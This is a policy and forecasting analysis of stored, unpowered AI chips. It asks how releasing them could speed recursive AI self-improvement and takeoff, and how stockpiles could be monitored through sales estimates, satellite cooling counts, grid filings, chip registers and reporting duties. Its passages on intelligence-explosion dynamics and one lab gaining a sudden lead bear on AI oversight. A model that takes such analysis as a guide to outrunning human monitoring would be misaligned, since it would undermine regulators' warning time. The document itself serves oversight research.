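| A quarter of the way to zero | 19% | 2.8-fold |
| The same proportional fall as in Texas | 11% | 3.1-fold |
| Everything gains power | 0% | 3.5-fold |

The third row seems the most likely of these if demand stays strong and many sites can get flexible connections. Running compute would then grow about 18% more than without the release, with the extra growth spread over twelve months.

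A slow release would also be incomplete. If it took four years, as in Texas, and efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the oldest chips would by then do only about a quarter as much work per megawatt as new ones, and many would probably never run. Stored accelerators still waiting after two or three years are more likely to be scrapped than to contribute to a late jump in compute.

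## What stored compute implies for takeoff speed

A release of stored compute could have a disproportionate effect if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A lab that can power more of its chips could run more AI researchers and experiments, and the resulting discoveries would improve the next generation of AI researchers.

### The research feedback loop

Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find even better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) calls this the core feedback loop. The loop uses compute to turn algorithms into a finished model (training compute), to run copies of that model as researchers (inference compute), and to test their ideas (experimental compute).

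Whether the loop can speed up by itself depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. Progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in compute or staff, if

*e*₁ + *e*₂*e*₃ > 1.

Here *e*₁ is the direct effect of *A* on the speed of further algorithmic improvement, *e*₂ is the effect of AI capability on that speed, and *e*₃ is the effect of *A* on AI capability. Suppose *e*₁ is 0.4, *e*₂ is 0.5 and *e*₃ is 1. The total is 0.9, so the growth rate gradually falls. If AI becomes more useful in research and *e*₂ rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises.

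In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. That would require AI research to become at least 15% more productive with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Engineers' reports implied an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, though the figure has been rising.

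Releasing stored compute gives the loop a one-time boost from outside. It speeds up research but doesn't change the total in the formula unless a shortage of compute was keeping *e*₂ low.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified this loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. A long summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes his method.

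Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, meaning their training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and assumes that more of it makes a system more capable. He estimates that the 100% system needs one to nine orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 20% system, with the most weight around four.

In Davidson's model, developers cross the later part of that gap faster than the earlier part, because they spend more on training once investors see what AI can do, and because AI takes over a growing share of the work of improving algorithms and chips. Davidson ran the model many times with different parameter values. His central result was about three years from 20% to 100%, and he expected AI far better than people within another year.

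The model's central date for human-level AI was 2043, which now looks much too late. Its estimate of the transition's length may still be right, though, and the model is still useful for estimating the effect of a release. With *u* at 25%, a release multiplies training compute by 1.33, or an eighth of an order of magnitude. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, this covers 3% of it, equal to about five weeks of a three-year transition.

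Running the finished AI could have a much bigger effect than training a slightly larger one. In one of Davidson's examples, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 20,000 human researchers two years, or 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, so it will take 4 million researcher-years. But a lab that can train such an AI in four months can run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training compute. If the copies could all work in parallel, they would finish the doubling in a month or less.

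A release would raise the number of copies to 133 million. If research can't make good use of 100 million, another 33 million will hardly matter.

### Would research stall without more experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for instance by designing more informative experiments. If it is below 1, the amount of experimental compute caps progress, however many researchers there are. Davidson chose a value for his model equivalent to a σ of about 0.67, based on similar cases in economics.

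Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58.

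But the largest training runs also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale required more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers can't substitute for such experiments at all.

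The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. An error in that ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but the true ratio may well have changed as the labs grew.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, thinks compute might not slow a software-driven acceleration until its late stages. Epoch AI, by contrast, has argued that the acceleration will stall if compute and researchers are complements. Its article *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the main reason to expect a bottleneck is that some algorithmic improvements help only at larger scale, but it calls the evidence shaky and allows that automated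 researchers might get around the problem.

Better judgment about which experiments to run would help them do so. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this judgment, describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is zero. But a lab can't avoid experiments entirely, so a value somewhat below 1 still seems plausible.

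### What a third more compute would do

The next table compares the two views for a release at *u* = 25%, assuming that labor and experimental compute start with equal weight and that all the new chips go to experiments.

| AI multiplies research labor by | Gain in research effort if compute is a bottleneck (σ = 0.67) | Gain if labor can replace compute (σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 15% | 16% |
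| 10 | 24% | 6% |
| 100 | 30% | 2% |
| No limit | 33% | 0% |

When AI contributes little to research, the answer is almost the same whether or not compute is a bottleneck. But as AI does more of the research, extra experiments become more valuable if compute is a bottleneck, because researchers have so many untested ideas, and nearly irrelevant if it isn't.

The lab could also use some of the new chips to run more AI researchers. If AI did all the research and the lab increased both researchers and experiments by a third, total effort would rise by a third under either view. Research would speed up by less than a third if the additional researchers duplicated one another's work.

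Even then, a release would save more time if AI has sped up research less. Suppose AI has already multiplied research labor by 100. If labor can replace compute, research is 35 times as fast as it was without AI, so a year of research at the pre-AI pace takes about ten days, and a third more effort saves two or three of those days. If compute is a bottleneck, research is only 3.3 times as fast, so the same work takes 3.6 months, and a third more effort saves almost a month.

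The effect on research speed also depends on how the lab uses its new chips. If only near-frontier experiments count, making training runs a third larger means that each experiment needs a third more compute. A lab with a third more compute for experiments could then run only as many as before. To speed up research, it would have to keep its training runs at their old size for a while, which would delay the larger model.

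### How fast software is improving

Better software lets existing chips do more without any new electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a basic measure of prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At this rate, algorithms deliver a gain of one third roughly every 3.7 months, the same gain as a release at *u* = 25%.

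AI is also getting more from each experiment. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small sample, and real research also involves choosing what to work on, so a lab's research as a whole is unlikely to be improving that quickly.

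Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Such estimates depend heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so a 13-fold drop in cost doesn't mean the same chips can serve 13 times as many users.

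| Source | What it measures | Rate | Time to a gain of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training needed to match an old model | 2.5-fold a year | 3.7 months |
| *TasteVal* | Research results per unit of experimental compute | Doubles every 3 months | 5 weeks |
| Epoch AI | Price of a given benchmark score | 13-fold a year | 6 weeks |

These rates overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. Stored chips still matter, because software that doubles what running chips can do also doubles what stored chips could do, so a release would still add a third. But it would be much less of a shock to developers who already get a gain of that size from software every few months.

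### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

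This doubling is in how fast scores rise on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not in research labor or the work each chip does. The estimate varies with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

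METR's researchers tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, because capability also depends on training compute. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor would have to become four to nine times as productive. She thinks the required gain is now nearer ten times because the easier ideas are gone, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

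Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for a matching increase in compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. His formula makes software progress proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45.

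His point is consistent with METR's finding, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. However, he infers it from what Anthropic had reason to do, not from a public record of its experiments. Anthropic did gain compute during the year. Renting Colossus 1 added about a quarter to what it was using at the end of 2025, but by Tadepalli's formula, 25% more research compute speeds up software progress by only 11%.

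By the same formula, a release at *u* = 25% would speed up software progress by 14%. Doubling the rate of progress through research compute alone would take 4.7 times as much compute. A release could supply that only if 79% of the lab's chips had lacked power before the release. AI's growing ability to do research is therefore probably a much larger source of acceleration than any plausible stock of stored chips.

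In the same assessment, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that is right, a lab such as Anthropic is not yet badly short of experimental compute, and extra chips would help it less than the table's bottleneck column suggests. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

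### Does moving early keep takeoff gradual?

Some people have argued that developers should build advanced AI sooner, while there is less spare hardware to run it. If the smartest AI needs nearly all the available chips, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies. In 2023, Sam Altman gave this as a reason for OpenAI's pace, and Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz have also argued for reaching advanced AI early and gradually. The same reasoning counts against a pause, since chips and algorithms could keep improving during it.

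In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a hardware overhang is not a good reason to race ahead. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, as the rise of humans suggests, so an AI that needed much of the world's hardware might still be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms. A human body runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. They also think that making AI safe takes time, which building more AI sooner doesn't provide.

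Their most convincing point is that when a lab finishes training a model, the same chips can run a huge number of copies, as in Davidson's example. This sudden supply of copies exists even if developers never pause and no chip has ever been idle. Moving early can make it smaller but can't remove it.

The comparison with human evolution is weaker evidence. It shows that a fast change is possible, but AI capabilities have so far risen fairly smoothly with compute. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that Altman later built far more hardware, which increases the overhang he had warned about. This casts doubt on his commitment to the argument, though the argument could still be right.

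The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that rival labs' leaders backed the idea but President Trump criticized it.

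### Does a power limit buy time or store up a jump?

A limit on data-center power can do both, and how much it does of each depends largely on chip buyers. Suppose a limit holds running compute constant for a year in which it would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold. The table assumes that every chip was running at the start and that normal growth resumes after the limit ends.

| What buyers do during the year | Jump if all stored chips then start at once | Lasting delay in compute |
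|---|---|---|
| Take all the chips they would have taken anyway | 2.6 times | None |
| Take half as much new compute | 1.8 times | 4.6 months |
| Take none | None | 12 months |

Each month of growth that the limit holds back adds to either the jump or the lasting delay. Even in the first row, developers can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers for a year, so their algorithms would probably be somewhat behind when the limit ended.

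A pause in training is likely to store up more compute than a power limit of the same length. During a pause, companies can keep their chips running for customers, and the revenue pays for more. When the pause ends, they can move those chips to training within days. Under a power limit, new chips earn nothing and lose value, so buyers have good reason to order fewer. Altman's argument would therefore be stronger against a pause than against a power limit. Heninger's search for past overhangs gives some reason to doubt that either would end in a very large jump.

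A power limit could make takeoff more gradual. If the limit halved the number of chips running when a breakthrough came, a lab could run only half as many copies of the new AI. The chips' owners would need months or years to power the rest, and that delay would provide some of the warning time that people who favor early development want.

A power limit alone would be too weak for Yudkowsky and Soares, who care most about having enough time. Suppose no new power reached AI chips for a year. Algorithms could still improve 2.5-fold, and replacing every old chip with a new one could raise efficiency by another 40%. Effective compute would grow 3.6-fold instead of 6.6-fold. On these assumptions, the freeze would delay growth by about four months, or six if nobody replaced any chips. The delay would be longer if a lack of experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

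Companies would also choose which work to cut. A lab that divides its compute equally between research and customers could lose a quarter of it and keep all of its research going by halving the customers' share. It would lose revenue but might accept that if it thought it was close to automating its own research. Tadepalli favors rules that restrict research compute directly. These would target the feedback loop much better than a limit on electricity, although regulators would need to know what each company's chips were doing.

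### When a release would matter most

A release would affect takeoff most if one company held a large stock of recent chips and received power for them just as AI became able to do most AI research. In the earlier example, a company with 80% of the world's stored accelerators would increase its running compute by 92%. If people still did most of its research, Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress would speed up by about 34%. If AI did nearly all of it, the company could run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, and research could speed up by as much as 92%.

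A year's worth of research would then take just over six months. Competitors would share the remaining stored chips and gain only 2 or 3%. After six months, the company would have done about five months' more research than a competitor that started level with it. This lead could decide which company reached a major breakthrough first, and it would leave governments less time to notice.

A stock that large would cost about $26 billion, though, and there is no evidence that anyone has one. A more realistic case is Amazon's racks going to Anthropic, which would add about 20% to Anthropic's compute. With that increase, a year's research would still take ten months, even if AI did all of it.

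The power would also have to arrive at the right time. If it came too early, the extra chips would mostly support human researchers and paying customers. If it came too late, software might already be improving so fast that a third more compute made little difference. At one doubling a month, software progress would produce the same gain as the release in under two weeks. If compute for experiments were a bottleneck, a release would matter for longer, but progress would also be slower.

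Current forecasts put this period close. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the group's dates only slightly.

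In the November update, every author expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Morgan Stanley expects the power shortage to last through 2028, so on these forecasts some chips could still be waiting for power when AI takes over most research.

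The main evidence for the update was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so much of the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the forecast. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with the estimate. According to Waldvogel, the company said in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development work, up from zero in February. But people still supervised that work, and the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which none of six leading models, working on the group's own tasks, met the standard it expects of an employee.

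The timing condition now looks the most likely of the three to hold. It looks much less likely that one company will have a large stock, and a slow release would weaken the effect further. Davidson expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in 1 to 12 months. Powering the world's stored accelerators would probably take one to three years, so many of the chips would start too late to affect that transition. If the forecasts are several years too early, the chips now in warehouses will be too old to matter much.

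## How a build-up and release could be monitored

Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips each one has in storage or when its sites will get power. Monitoring a build-up means tracking the gap between delivered and running compute at each owner, and the dates when new power could close it. A worldwide total isn't enough, because one company could own most of a modest global stock. Outsiders have to estimate the gap from six kinds of evidence, none of which measures it directly.

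| Signal | What it measures | Usual delay | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales estimates | Chips delivered, by type | One to two months after a quarter ends | Epoch AI; research firms that charge for access |
| Customs records | Value of computer hardware crossing a border | One to two months for one country, longer for world totals | Customs and statistics agencies |
| Company accounts | Money spent on equipment and buildings not yet in use | About six weeks after a quarter ends | Listed companies |
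| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators and substations | Days to months | Epoch AI; SemiAnalysis, for paying clients |
| Utility and grid filings | Power requested, approved and used | Weeks to months | Grid operators, utilities and regulators |
| Rental prices | How scarce working chips are | Days | Ornn and other price trackers |

### Counting deliveries

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products. It splits that revenue among chip types, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter ending in January 2025. At $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that is 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs.

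Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs and four million of the older Hopper generation outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% too low, and 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, about 8% too high.

Custom chips are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and doesn't publish volumes, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per TPU, which is the cost of making one plus a profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%. Both margins are plausible, and the lower one gives an estimate of the number of chips that is more than 40% higher.

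The first published estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, 2.5 million, is the worst known error. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Even that figure is ambiguous, because Amazon wrote that the chips had "landed", which could mean they had arrived or were running.

Most of Epoch AI's ranges for one chip type in one quarter extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total should be more accurate, since some of these errors cancel. The sales count also inflates the gap, because it includes chips that server manufacturers have bought but not yet passed on and never subtracts chips that owners have retired.

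Customs records offer a partly independent check, but they don't have a category for AI chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up trade under three product codes that cover servers, graphics processors and parts. These codes include ordinary computers and miss some AI products. Countries also disagree about which code to use. In July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the code for processing units, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under it. Across all three codes, the totals were much closer, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion.

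The totals don't always agree so well. In February 2025 Taiwan recorded $7.3 billion of exports and the United States $5.3 billion of imports, perhaps partly because goods take time to arrive. The gaps can be larger in narrower categories. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, calculates that domestic production and reported chip imports account for only half of American chip consumption. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished products.

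Customs data are most useful for identifying which country received the chips, and Epoch AI launched an explorer for this purpose in October 2026. The data don't identify the final owner, and they miss smuggled chips. The reported cases of smuggling into China that Epoch AI has collected total well over 100,000 chips.

### Reading company accounts

Company accounts are useful because each set covers a single owner. A cloud company's stored chips usually appear under "construction in progress". "Inventory" more often means goods for sale, so that is the line to check at Nvidia and the server manufacturers.

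CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2025 show what a build-up might look like. Delays at one of its developers held capital spending to $1.9 billion, less than expected, while its construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026*. The company's announcement on Business Wire put its active power at 590 MW, up 120 MW in the quarter, out of 2.9 GW under contract.

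The $2.8 billion could be chips waiting for a delayed building, but it could also be data centers without chips. At $3 million for a rack of 72, it would buy about 67,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers puts the cost of buildings, land and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt, so the same sum would pay for about 230 MW of data centers before any chips are installed.

Companies could settle this by dividing construction in progress into servers and everything else. Alphabet already gives investors a similar split for its spending. Tom's Hardware's *Alphabet goes cash flow negative for the first time* reports that about 60% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 went into servers. A similar split for equipment not yet in service would be much more informative and would take companies almost no effort to provide.

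### Measuring connected power

AI data centers produce so much heat that most of them need large cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and fans, and measures their size. From the specifications of hundreds of products, its researchers have worked out how much heat equipment of a given type and size can remove. They then calculate

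IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

A data center needs more cooling than its IT power (the electricity available to servers and network equipment) alone would require, because lights and power supplies also produce heat. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. An estimate based on the water flow listed in a permit was almost exactly the same.

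Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Confusing two kinds of cooling equipment once produced a figure of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too high for a building of its size. Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

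The cooling model has two weaknesses that matter especially for stored chips. It doesn't work on Amazon, the company with the clearest record of warehousing racks, because Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside. Cooling equipment can also be in place before the electricity is, so an ordinary photograph would not have revealed that the two finished data centers in Santa Clara had no power. Thermal images from drones can help, because working chips give off heat.

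Epoch AI's public data cover 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. Some entries include expected dates. For instance, *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power in September 2026 and projects 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies but does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

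Grid filings are better evidence of whether a site has electricity. In ERCOT's records, a gap between the power large users are approved to draw and the power they are drawing is a good sign that sites are about to start up. Most regions publish less than Texas, and few filings separate AI from other computing.

Meter readings also have to be interpreted carefully. AI data centers typically use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If 10 GW of chips were all installed and working normally, they might draw 7 GW, and subtracting one figure from the other would wrongly suggest that 3 GW of chips were in storage.

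Rents respond faster than any other signal, but they don't show how many chips are idle. They can also fall for reasons other than a release, as they did in November 2026, so a fall doesn't prove that a release has begun.

### Why the two estimates must be independent

Subtracting running chips from delivered chips reveals idle ones only if the estimate of deliveries doesn't depend on the estimate of running chips. Some published figures don't meet this condition. Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its count of Amazon's chips partly on AWS data centers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips running at a known site and another 50,000 in a warehouse. An analyst who infers the company's purchases from the site will count 100,000 chips bought and 100,000 running, and will miss the 50,000 in the warehouse.

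The site estimates depend in turn on the chip-purchase data, because when the chips at a site are unknown, Epoch's researchers assume that the owner installed whatever it was buying one quarter earlier. They avoid circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of each dataset. Anyone who downloads the two datasets and subtracts one from the other has to do the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that estimates of who owns which chips also rely heavily on whatever analyst research is public.

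The worldwide total has the same problem. The 96 sites hold an estimated 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%, so dividing their 19.6 GW by 0.46 gives about 43 GW for the world. But the 46% comes from comparing the sites with total chip sales, so the 43 GW can't be used as an independent check on how many of the delivered chips are connected.

An estimate of idle chips can also look like a measurement when it rests on an assumed delay. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned chips equal to 2.31 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that 74% of them were running, which would leave about 600,000 H100-equivalents idle. Epoch derived the 74% by assuming that chips take between 1.5 and six months to start working, not by counting idle chips, and its documentation describes detailed evidence on these delays as "lacking".

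A sound comparison would start with chip sales on one side and cooling equipment, permits and grid records on the other, and express both in IT power, which excludes cooling and other losses. The chips behind the 30 GW figure for 2025 draw about 12 GW themselves. Servers and network equipment bring this to about 21 GW, based on overheads that Epoch AI derives from one Nvidia system. Cooling and other losses bring the total to 29 GW if they add 40%, or 25 GW if they add 20%, the value assumed for efficient operators such as Google and Amazon. Using IT power avoids this 4 GW of uncertainty.

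### How wide the error is

Suppose the chips delivered so far need an estimated 10 GW and AI data centers have an estimated 8 GW connected, each give or take 15%. The chips could then need anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5 GW, and connected capacity could be anywhere from 6.8 to 9.2 GW. The central estimate is a 2 GW shortfall, but the actual figure could be anywhere from a 4.7 GW shortfall to a 0.7 GW surplus.

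Both errors are unlikely to reach their limits in opposite directions. If they are independent, the combined uncertainty is

√(1.5² + 1.2²) = 1.9 GW,

so the gap probably lies between 0.1 and 3.9 GW. That range includes both a trivial stock and one that would raise running compute by almost half. The table shows how much better data would narrow it.

| Extra data | Probable size of the gap |
|---|---|
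| None | 0.1 to 3.9 GW |
| Connected capacity to within 5% | 0.4 to 3.6 GW |
| Deliveries to within 5% | 0.7 to 3.3 GW |
| Both to within 5% | 1.4 to 2.6 GW |
| A direct count of idle chips to within 25% | 1.5 to 2.5 GW |

A rough count of the idle chips would be more useful than excellent estimates of the two totals, because a small percentage error in a large total can be as big as the gap between the two.

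A direct count could also record why the chips were idle. If delivered compute doubles every eight months, a routine wait of 2.6 months between delivery and operation leaves 20% of it not yet running. That would account for all 2 GW in this example, and more electricity would not bring any of it into use sooner.

An error of 15% is fairly optimistic for connected capacity. The site estimates share a cooling model, so a mistake in the model could affect many of them together. If the errors at individual sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total for 96 sites of similar size would usually be within about 4% of the true figure. Sites that nobody has found are a bigger problem than the shared model.

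Changes in the estimated gap are more reliable than any single estimate of it. Suppose that six months later the estimates are 14 GW delivered and 9 GW connected, so the apparent gap has grown from 2 to 5 GW. If the delivery estimates were 15% too high on both dates, the true gap would have grown from 0.7 to 3.2 GW. The estimates would then overstate the gap by 1.3 GW at first and 1.8 GW later, but overstate its growth by only 0.5 GW.

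### What current rules cover

Most AI laws set their thresholds by training computation, so a warehouse full of chips doesn't trigger them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Regulators can therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, but not how many chips the developer has or when those chips will start running.

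California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires an inventory of chips.

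A release could cross these thresholds quickly. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. Amazon's $14 billion of racks could do it in less than two days. If an owner used the same chips only to serve customers, their operations would never count toward the thresholds.

The US federal government came closest to collecting the right information under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order told companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. But a cluster counted only if its machines could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 50,000 H100s. The machines also had to be in a single data center with fast connections between them, so racks stored in a warehouse would not have qualified. President Trump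 revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

Europe also requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use and installed capacity once a year. These reports could improve estimates of running compute in Europe, but annual reporting is too slow to catch a release, and the known stocks of stored chips are in the United States.

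### Chip registers and location checks

A register would record each chip when its maker sells it and whenever it changes hands. This would identify each chip's owner and measure deliveries far more accurately than dividing revenue by price. To measure the gap between chips delivered and chips in use, the register would also have to record when each chip started working. The proposed treaty on superintelligence goes further than a register, and its definition of a chip cluster is broad enough to include a single rack in storage.

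Location checks could supply the date a chip is first switched on. In one common design, a chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the time the reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. A stored chip has no power and can't answer, so its first reply would show that it had been switched on. A register combined with these checks could track releases almost as they happened. The chips that had never replied would be stored, broken or smuggled.

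The Chip Security Act, a 2025 congressional bill, would require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. The bill is meant to stop smuggling and does not cover chips that stay in the country, so it would miss chip inventories like Amazon's.

### Would a duty to report stored chips help?

A narrower rule could require large owners to report how many delivered chips they have not yet turned on, why, where they plan to install them and when they expect to have power for them. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few reports would probably cover most of the idle chips. These companies need the same information to run their businesses, and leaked emails suggest that Amazon already collects much of it.

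The dates would be less reliable than the counts, because building schedules slip and even a team at Amazon lacked a clear forecast for its racks. A missed date would still help the regulator, because it means the stock of idle chips will grow if deliveries continue.

Quarterly reports could come too late. If owners have 40 days to file, a stock of idle chips that builds up just after one reporting date might stay hidden for more than four months. At xAI's pace, an owner could install 100,000 GPUs in that time. A useful rule would therefore also require owners to give notice, perhaps 30 days, before starting up a large block of stored chips at once.

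The paperwork would cost little for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment. It would be a bigger burden for smaller cloud companies, which is a reason to exempt companies with fewer than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents in storage.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is a more serious objection. A competitor could use the reports to work out when a lab could train a larger model. Nvidia could judge how badly a customer needed its next delivery, and traders could bet against a company with too many idle chips. A regulator could protect most of this information by keeping individual reports confidential and publishing only national totals, but the public would have to rely on the regulator to notice when one company held most of the idle chips.

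Security is a concern too, because a list of warehouses full of $3 million racks would attract thieves, spies and saboteurs. But the regulator could estimate a release date from a region and the name of the destination site, without street addresses.

Companies could also avoid the rule legally by leaving racks with the manufacturer until a site was ready, or by bolting them into an unpowered hall and calling them installed. To prevent this, the definition would have to include finished chips that a seller is holding for a named buyer, and depend on whether a chip has run, regardless of its location.

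The extra warning seems worth having if it takes two or three additional lines in a broader report on compute, but a separate law would be hard to justify. A regulator that knew only about stored chips would miss larger shifts, such as Anthropic renting all of Colossus 1, where every chip was already running.

### Signs that would justify more concern

The lead times below are rough estimates of how long before a release each sign would become visible, after allowing for delays in the data.

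| Sign | Why it matters | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's deliveries outgrow its new power for two quarters in a row | It is probably building up a stock | 6 to 18 months |
| The owner keeps ordering at the same pace after its sites fall behind schedule | The usual limit on a build-up isn't working | 6 to 12 months |
| Stored chips equal a third of what a leading lab is running, and the lab has a contract to use them | A release could raise the lab's compute by a third | 3 to 12 months |
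| Several finished sites with the same owner need the same approval | One decision could start them all | Up to the decision, plus one to three months for installation |
| A grid operator clears those sites to start in the same quarter | The release has a date | Weeks to 3 months |
| Power use at the sites jumps although deliveries have not | The release has begun | None |

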